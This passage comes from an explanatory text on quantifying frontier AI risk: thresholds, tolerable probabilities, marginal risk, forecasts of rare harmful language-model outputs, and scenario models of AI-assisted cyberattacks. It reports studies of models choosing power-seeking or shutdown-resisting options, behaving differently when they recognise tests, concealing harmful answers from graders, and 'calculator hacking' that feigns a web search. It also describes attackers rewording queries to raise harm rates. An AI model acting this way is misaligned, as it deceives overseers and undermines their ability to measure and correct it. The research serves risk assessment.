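$$\Delta P \approx N\,b\,q\,(s-s_0),$$

where $N$ is the number of groups that try to use the model for an attack each year, $b$ the share that gets past its safeguards, and $q$ the chance that a working weapon kills more than 50 people. A group succeeds in making the weapon with probability $s$ if the model helps and $s_0$ if it does not. Let $N$ be 5 and $q$ be 0.2, so that their product is 1. Without safeguards, $b$ is also 1, and the model may raise a group's chance of success by at most 0.0001.

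No experiment could directly measure an increase this small. But suppose that making the weapon takes five independent steps, and that a novice has a 10 per cent chance of completing each. Then $s_0 = 0.1^5 = 0.00001$, and $s$ may be at most 0.00011. The fifth root of 0.00011 is 0.16, so a model reaches the capability threshold if it raises novices' success rate at each step from 10 to 16 per cent. A trial would need about 490 people with the model and 490 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

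If the company adds safeguards that stop 99 per cent of the groups, $b$ falls to 0.01 and $s$ may rise to about 0.01, or 40 per cent per step. The next trigger is set at that level because these safeguards are no longer sufficient above it.

The result depends far more on the assumption that the steps are independent than on the number of groups that try. If 50 groups try each year instead of five, the first trigger moves from 16 to 11.5 per cent, and if one group tries every two years, it moves to 25 per cent. But if the same few talented groups succeed at every step and all others fail, raising the success rate per step from 10 to 16 per cent raises the overall rate by the same amount, which is 600 times the limit. A risk model can also omit a route entirely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse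 remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

For these reasons, Koessler and her co-authors want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it. They would let risk estimates influence decisions more directly as the estimates improve.

### Choosing the tolerable probability

Koessler and her co-authors give no basis for the regulator's limit of one in 10,000 in that example, and they do not supply a figure of their own. They do report limits from other industries, including the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic failure and two limits from the British nuclear industry. Under the nuclear limits, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between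 two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find that rule vague and think it can stifle innovation.

The nuclear figures are hard to transfer to AI, partly because each applies to a single plant. If a regulator allowed each AI model a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and 20 such models were in use, the combined chance would be about one in 500 a year, or 9.5 per cent over 50 years. A limit for the whole industry would stop the total from rising with the number of models, but somebody would have to divide it among competitors.

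They also limit the risk to an individual, which works badly for harms that could affect everybody at once. A yearly chance of one in a million that AI kills every human being would be broadly acceptable by the individual standard, although it amounts to more than 8,000 expected deaths a year. Many regulators therefore set stricter limits for accidents with more victims, usually as a line on a graph of yearly frequency against number of deaths. If the line allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years, and the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it allows accidents with ten million or more deaths once in ten billion years. Nobody could verify such a figure for an AI model, whereas an aircraft maker can at least estimate a small probability from the measured failure rates of parts. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,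 arguments for the safety of AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

Weighing costs against benefits, as van Dantzig did for dikes, can give a much higher figure. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), considered an AI that raises incomes by a rate $g$ of 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly risk $\delta$ of 1 per cent that humanity dies out. Society can use it for $T$ years, then stop and keep the gains. If people value income logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same to them, society should choose $T$ to maximise

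$$e^{-\delta T}\,(v + gT).$$

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the value of a year of life after $T$ years of growth, where $v$ is its value today, which Jones set at six times a year's consumption. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta} - \frac{v}{g} = 100 - 60 = 40 \text{ years},$$

and a probability of extinction of $1-e^{-0.4}$, or 33 per cent. But if extra income loses its value somewhat faster, so that doubling a person's income divides the value of another dollar by four instead of two, the best choice is about four and a half years and a 4 per cent probability. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable. The tolerable risk therefore changes by a factor of eight with the curvature of a function that nobody can observe directly, much as estimates of extreme losses depend on the shape of the tail.

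The calculation also treats humanity as one person who takes the risk and gets the benefits. But an AI company earns money from a model while people who never use it share the risk. Koessler and her co-authors say that deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, account for the cost of safeguards and treat uncertainty involves value judgments, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to make them.

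Regulators could also ask the public what risks they would tolerate, or infer this from what people already do. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr took the second approach and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. By that standard, a catastrophe caused by AI would call for the stricter limit, because most people's exposure to it would be involuntary. But when Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues questioned a group of people in Oregon in the 1970s about 30 activities and technologies, the group thought that most were riskier than they should be. So people don't necessarily find a risk acceptable just because they live with it. Surveying the public is also difficult, because few people can say whether they would prefer a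 limit of one in 100,000 or one in a million. AI experts are usually asked how likely a catastrophe is, which doesn't settle what probability should be allowed.

### Marginal risk

A company may not need to know the total risk if it can show that its model adds little to it. This added risk, called marginal risk, is measured against a baseline, so the result depends on what the baseline contains. In its tier for known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons makes a similar comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed. If a company instead compares its model with everything now available, including its competitors' latest models, the baseline rises with every release.

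Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack is 0.1 per cent before any of these models exist. Five companies each release four models a year, and each release is acceptable if it adds little to the risk that exists at the time. The table shows the yearly probability under two rules, assuming every release adds as much risk as the rule allows.

| Releases | Each may add 0.01 percentage points | Each may add a tenth of the current risk |
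|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 20 (one year) | 0.30% | 0.67% |
| 40 (two years) | 0.50% | 4.5% |
| 60 (three years) | 0.70% | 30% |

Although every company has kept to its limit, the risk is seven times what it was under the stricter rule and 300 times under the other. With a fixed baseline, a company would have to count the increases from earlier models as part of its own model's risk, so the first release would use up the 0.01 points. This assumes that all the models help the same attackers in the same way. If each model's safeguards fail for different people, the increases add up even with a fixed baseline.

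When each company measures only the marginal risk of its own model, there can also be a risk that no company counts. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the probability of harm by 0.05 percentage points if released alone, but would add nothing if the other model were already available. Once both are released, each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would lower the probability by 0.05 points.

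Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other companies did, and to pause if it could not. It justified its 2026 rewrite of that policy by arguing that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The argument is sound if competitors would release equally dangerous models anyway. But each company is judging its rivals' intentions, and those rivals can cite that company as their own reason to go ahead.

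Anthropic's policy partly guards against misuse of the argument. If the company considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead by its own small share of that risk, it must publish a report analyzing its competitors and the benefits of going ahead. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add only a limited amount to the overall risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time.

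### False precision and conflicts of interest

A number can look more reliable than the reasoning behind it. The physicist Arthur Compton recalled in 1959 that the builders of the first atomic bomb would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability, saying the physicists had concluded that ignition was impossible. Critics of numerical thresholds for AI worry that risk estimates could mislead in the same way, and that a company can adjust its assumptions until its estimate falls below the limit.

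Verbal ratings have the same weakness, but it is harder to notice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell from those words whether the risk rose by half or tenfold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If "very unlikely" means 0.1 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 80 per cent, the remaining risk is one in 5,000. If they mean 10 and 50 per cent, it is one in 20. A published range would show how uncertain the company is, and others could dispute it. Koessler and her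 co-authors address false precision by treating the estimate as one consideration among several, so that a decision never depends on it alone.

The conflict of interest would remain. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Banks also calculated their own risk under the 1996 rule, but supervisors counted the days when losses exceeded the forecast. There is no such count for AI companies, so an estimate that is far too low could go unnoticed until a disaster.

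Outside review is the main substitute, and it has led to real disagreement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report of February 2026 did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The terms of such reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of that review, though it redacted nothing. For the review published in November, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review whenever a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information.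 In other cases the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, which may be public or private. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company.

Companies have sometimes acted against their commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it halted work over Astra. The conflict of interest matters most when the evidence is unclear and confidential. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could rule out having met its research threshold only through assessments "more subjective than we would like". By November, it judged that it had met the threshold, based partly on forecasts for models that did not yet exist. METR could not publish those forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them as useful to competitors.

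## Language models: forecasting rare harmful outputs from small tests

Researchers have no record of AI catastrophes to extrapolate from, but they can count how often a language model gives harmful answers. Rare harmful answers can go unnoticed because developers test a model on only hundreds or thousands of queries before release, while deployed models answer billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answers, the 3/n bound still allows a rate as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean three million harmful answers at a billion queries a day.

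Counting passes and failures also loses information. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A test may record refusals for two queries even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other has one of one in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities in small tests and used them to forecast how dangerous the worst of many more queries would be.

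### A line through the ten riskiest queries

An elicitation probability $p$ cannot exceed 1, so a straight line through the probabilities themselves would soon reach impossible values. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, converted each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}.$$

The score rises with the probability and can take any value, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

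They assumed that the highest scores behave like those of the Gumbel type in extreme value theory. For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the share of queries that score above a high level $\psi$ is

$$S(\psi) = 1-\exp\left\{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right\} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, with $a = -1/\beta$ and $b = \mu/\beta$. The score $Q(n)$ that one query in $n$ exceeds is the point where $S$ equals $1/n$:

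$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, this score rises linearly with $\ln n$. To find the line, the analyst takes the ten highest scores in the test, pairs each with the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fits $a$ and $b$ by least squares. Extending the line to larger values of $n$ gives the forecast.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest, which marks the top 1 per cent, has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest, which marks the top 0.1 per cent, has a probability of one in 10,000. Between these points $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the line runs through both points, every further tenfold increase in $n$ divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5 again.

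| Share of queries | One query in | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The developer should expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to yield a harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, about 170 times as often as any query in the test. The line also implies that about one query in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 per cent. Adding up the whole tail gives an average probability of about 1.3 in a million per query, so a million queries with one answer each have a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The riskiest 0.1 per cent of queries account for about nine-tenths of that average.

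Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computation used to train it, and they suggest that searching more queries for the riskiest one is a similar kind of optimisation. Even if the Gumbel assumption is exactly right, ten scores determine the slope only to within about 30 per cent at best. An error of that size would change the forecast from 1.7 per cent to 0.5 or 4.2 per cent.

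### Accuracy of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues first studied misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. From each test set, they forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query draws out the harmful output) in the deployment set, then compared it with the actual figure. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. Sampling enough answers to every query was impractical, so they used the model's output probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence.

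The comparison baseline assumes normally distributed scores. It takes the mean and standard deviation from all the test queries, so ordinary queries determine the shape of its tail. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Fitted line | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a limit | 0.8 | 3.7 |
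| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 means it was off by a factor of about 250. The fitted line came within a factor of ten of the highest probability 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's barely improved.

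The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate makes an unsafe model look safe. The line underestimated the highest probability in 34 per cent of cases, and the baseline did so in 72 per cent. The methods differed most in estimating the share of queries above a limit, where the baseline was typically wrong by a factor of more than 4,000. As with the Gaussian model of trading losses, a moderate error in the size of an extreme value leads to a much larger error in its estimated frequency.

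One sentence is a narrow measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a revealing keyword. The line's average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. The error was 0.47, or a factor of 3, when they assumed that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. When the highest probability rose from below 50 per cent in the test to above it in deployment, the line predicted the change 75 per cent of the time. However, this task was easier than the first, because a hundred samples cannot measure probabilities far below 1 per cent, which left less room for large errors.

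To test forecasts of misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give an assistant its role and tone. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one option in which the model sought power, resisted being shut down or moved itself elsewhere. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 12. When no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50 per cent, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the line's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. The two methods did about equally well when the results were averaged over groups of ten questions. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do when acting freely.

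Forecasts can also help with red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. Jones and colleagues imagined a tester with a fixed budget who must choose between two models to write the queries, one costing 10 to 100 times as much per query as the other. In 223 such comparisons, choosing by forecast was right about which model would find the more dangerous query 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

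These tests extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating over six, and the experiments give no evidence that the line stays straight that far.

### Importance sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure, with less computation, the elicitation probability of any harmful answer rather than just one sentence. They used importance sampling, which meant drawing answers from a less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are more common, and weighting each one to correct for the difference between the two versions.

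Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ to a query, and $q(x)$ the probability that the less safe version gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_x p(x)h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x),$$

so the average of $h(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$ over $k$ answers from the less safe version estimates the original model's elicitation probability:

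$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one. If the less safe version gives harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, 500 samples from it contain about 100. The weights on those answers average $0.0001/0.2$, or one in 2,000, so the estimate is $100/2{,}000/500 = 0.0001$, which matches the original model's rate.

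The method goes wrong if the less safe version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original model gives. Suppose that half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the less safe version produces only once in 100,000 samples. In 199 out of 200 tests with 500 samples each, no such answer appears and the estimate is about half the true figure. In the remaining test, it is about 100 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but a developer who runs only one test will usually underestimate the risk.

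Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling and other methods on very small models. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment, for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against results from more than four billion random inputs. Importance sampling did best, while fitting a Gaussian to the model's internal scores and extending it into the tail was barely better than giving the same well-chosen guess for every output.

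Angell and colleagues studied full answers from five open models. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safeguards, and used an AI judge to rate the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer, first when the model gave its most likely answer and then when it had 10,000 attempts.

| Model | Likeliest answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
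|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If it mislabelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce harmful output at least once in 10,000 attempts, even if the model never produced any. The differences between models suggest that most of the effect is real for the weaker ones, but an error rate of one in 50,000 could account for all of Olmo's 17.9 per cent.

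Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it saved the most samples where these were rarest. But 10,000 direct samples can confirm probabilities only down to about one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that importance sampling is accurate for rarer answers.

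A later test gave less favourable results. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew a billion answers from a small model to measure how often it showed simple behaviours such as swearing. They then tested whether several methods could reproduce the model's own examples of each behaviour, using 21 combinations of a prompt and a behaviour with rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. No method, including that of Angell and colleagues, did this accurately with little computation. The methods that reproduced the examples less accurately also gave less accurate estimates of the rate. Every method did worse on two behaviours, including encouraging suicide, that took an AI judge to recognise.

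Better estimates of single queries could still improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues by replacing the probability of one sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same suggestion for a related method. Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast themselves. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test queries has an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

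$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

One test used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were close. The test was easy because the random split put different wordings of the same request in both sets, and the second set was only a little more than twice the size of the first.

### From a forecast to a release threshold

A developer can turn a forecast into a release threshold by setting the highest acceptable value before the test. In the earlier example of a limit on biological attacks, the safeguards had to stop 99 per cent of the groups that tried to use the model. If each group sends 1,000 queries like those in the test, and the average elicitation probability is 1.3 in a million, as in the worked example, a group has a 0.13 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, well below the permitted 1 per cent.

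However, this margin is too small, because forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were typically wrong by a factor of 20. If the rate were 20 times as high, each group would have a 2.6 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer. To allow for this error, the developer should require a forecast of at most 0.05 per cent, which this model would not meet. To estimate the overall risk, the developer also needs other evidence on the number of groups and the chance that a harmful answer leads to a working weapon and many deaths.

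The calculation assumes that people send queries at random from the tested mix, but attackers can repeat a promising query or reword it. A group that finds the query with an elicitation probability of 1.7 per cent has a 64 per cent chance of success in 60 attempts. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is too small to confirm by direct sampling, but direct sampling did confirm the general effect. In a sample of 100 requests, using the most dangerous wording raised the share that produced harm within 100 answers from 11 to 61 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5 to 31 per cent for Phi-4.

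A safer release threshold would therefore limit the highest elicitation probability that a persistent attacker could find, not just the average. The highest probability is harder to forecast because it depends on how well people search. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive users, but they suggest continuing the forecasts after release. A developer could refit the line to real queries and estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk reaches the limit. In the worked example, the first query with an elicitation probability of 5 per cent should appear after about 590,000 queries.

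### Comparison with real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often its models would give bad answers with the rates it found after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data. The researchers cut each conversation off after a message from the user and had a newer model write the next answer. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of bad answer in these simulated conversations and later in real ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026.

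The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. That is much better than the factor of 50 for the fitted line, but the behaviours were far more common. Most occurred between one and a few hundred times per 100,000 answers, so the researchers could count them directly. The study supports testing on realistic queries, but it does not test extrapolation to events absent from the sample.

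For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. A developer who relied on this forecast and had a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model, then found that the real rate was more than three times the limit.

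Changes in what users asked caused smaller errors. Without the technical differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts from public conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. But these were successive models with similar uses, and a model with new abilities may attract new kinds of query. If the riskiest queries in the worked example became ten times as common, the average chance of harm would rise tenfold, even though the model had not changed.

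Estimates can depend even more on the mix of queries when testers invent them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts make models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The method, which needs no access to a model's internal workings, keeps the prompts with the longest answers, generates similar ones, and repeats the selection. If each of four stages keeps a tenth of the prompts, the final group represents one random prompt in 10,000. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution the random prompts came from, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

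Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It identified 99 to 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests, and mistook 5 per cent of real conversations for them. In tests of alignment, the model's written reasoning referred to its oversight in 62 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use. Simulated conversations came much closer to the real figures. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, all its measured elicitation probabilities will be too low. Ten scores could then lie on a perfectly straight line and still give a forecast that is far too low, and the developer could not detect the error from those scores.

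A good fit can also hide errors by the automated judge. If a behaviour's true rate is 1.3 in a million, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would make the measured rate more than 70 times too high. Missing half of the harmful answers would halve the measured rate, and a judge may miss nearly all of them if a model conceals what it is doing. OpenAI's graders read the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues expect this to become less reliable if future models reason less openly. They also used the same grader for forecasts and outcomes, so a harmful answer that it consistently missed would not appear as a forecasting error.

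Direct counting is unlikely to find the rarest failures. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability if no earlier user had reason to make a request that would trigger it.

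## AI-assisted cyberattacks: risk built up from scenarios and expert estimates

Developers can sample a language model's answers as often as they like, but nobody can do the same with cyberattacks. Criminals do not publish their failures, victims often keep quiet about their losses, and the attacks that a new AI model might make possible have not happened yet. To estimate the probability of such an event, analysts break it into steps that have a record, or that experts can at least judge, and multiply. If an attack succeeds only when all of its $n$ steps succeed, its probability is

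$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1)\cdots P(s_n\mid s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}),$$

where each factor is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones. The earlier example of a biological attack used a simple version of this formula, with independent steps.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers used this method to estimate the risk of a meltdown. The Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, relied on event trees. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of one accident, and adding the results for every branch that ends in a melted core gives the total probability of a meltdown. The total came to about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

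In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, there should have been 0.7 accidents in that time, but there were three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which damaged five cores. If the rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two US reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. But at Fukushima one tsunami knocked out backup power to several reactors, a shared cause like the faulty power supply in the aircraft example.

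### Six steps from a scenario to a sum of money

Ziosi and colleagues cite several recent proposals to adapt nuclear and aviation practice to frontier AI. The most detailed attempt to do this quantitatively comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

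Analysts start by choosing scenarios. Combining the methodology's example lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possible scenarios. The researchers kept nine, ranging from amateurs who redirect invoices to national agencies that steal weapons designs. They favoured attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help.

The second step breaks each scenario into factors. Expected damage per year is

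$$R = N \times A \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. The researchers divide $P$ into stages, using a standard catalogue of what attackers do.

In the third step, they estimate every factor assuming AI gives attackers no useful help. These baselines come from police reports, security companies' surveys and individual cases. An outside expert reviewed each model. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

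The fourth step is to choose tests of AI ability. The cyber models use two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time for Cybench and a language model's judgement for BountyBench.

Experts then connect the benchmarks to the factors. For each factor, they consider five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate what the factor would be if that task were the hardest an AI could reliably solve and attackers had full use of that AI. They give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They discuss their estimates as a group and then revise them privately. The sixth step combines all the estimates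 by simulation.

This takes a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so they worked on only that one. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

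### A ransomware model with its numbers

The human experts worked on a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, copy their data, lock their files and demand a ransom.

To estimate the number of groups without AI, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 affiliates, the people or groups who carry out attacks with software rented from larger gangs. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40 per cent of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both copy and lock data, and that 29 per cent of the remainder get in by the route in the scenario. This leaves nine or ten groups. Surveys support some of these shares, while others are guesses.

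| Factor, without AI | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Ransom per success, allowing for victims who refuse | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Nine stages of the attack can fail, and their estimated chances of success lie between 50 and 90 per cent:

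$$P = 0.6\times0.5\times0.7\times0.85\times0.65\times0.9\times0.9\times0.85\times0.8 \approx 0.064.$$

The expected damage is therefore

$$R = 10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year},$$

from about 128 successful attacks.

A short calculation shows how uncertain this figure is. Suppose that the logarithm of each factor follows a Gaussian distribution. If 90 per cent of the probability lies between $a$ and $b$, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

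$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{3.29}.$$

This gives 1.12 for the number of groups and 0.58 for the attempts. Combining the published ranges for the stages gives about 0.76 for the chance of success, and the two costs together give about 0.41. If the factors are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation for the total is

$$\sqrt{1.12^2+0.58^2+0.76^2+0.41^2} \approx 1.53.$$

The 90 per cent range then extends a factor of $e^{1.645\times1.53}\approx 12$ in each direction, from about $8 million to $1.3 billion. The number of groups, which has little to do with technology, accounts for more than half of the variance.

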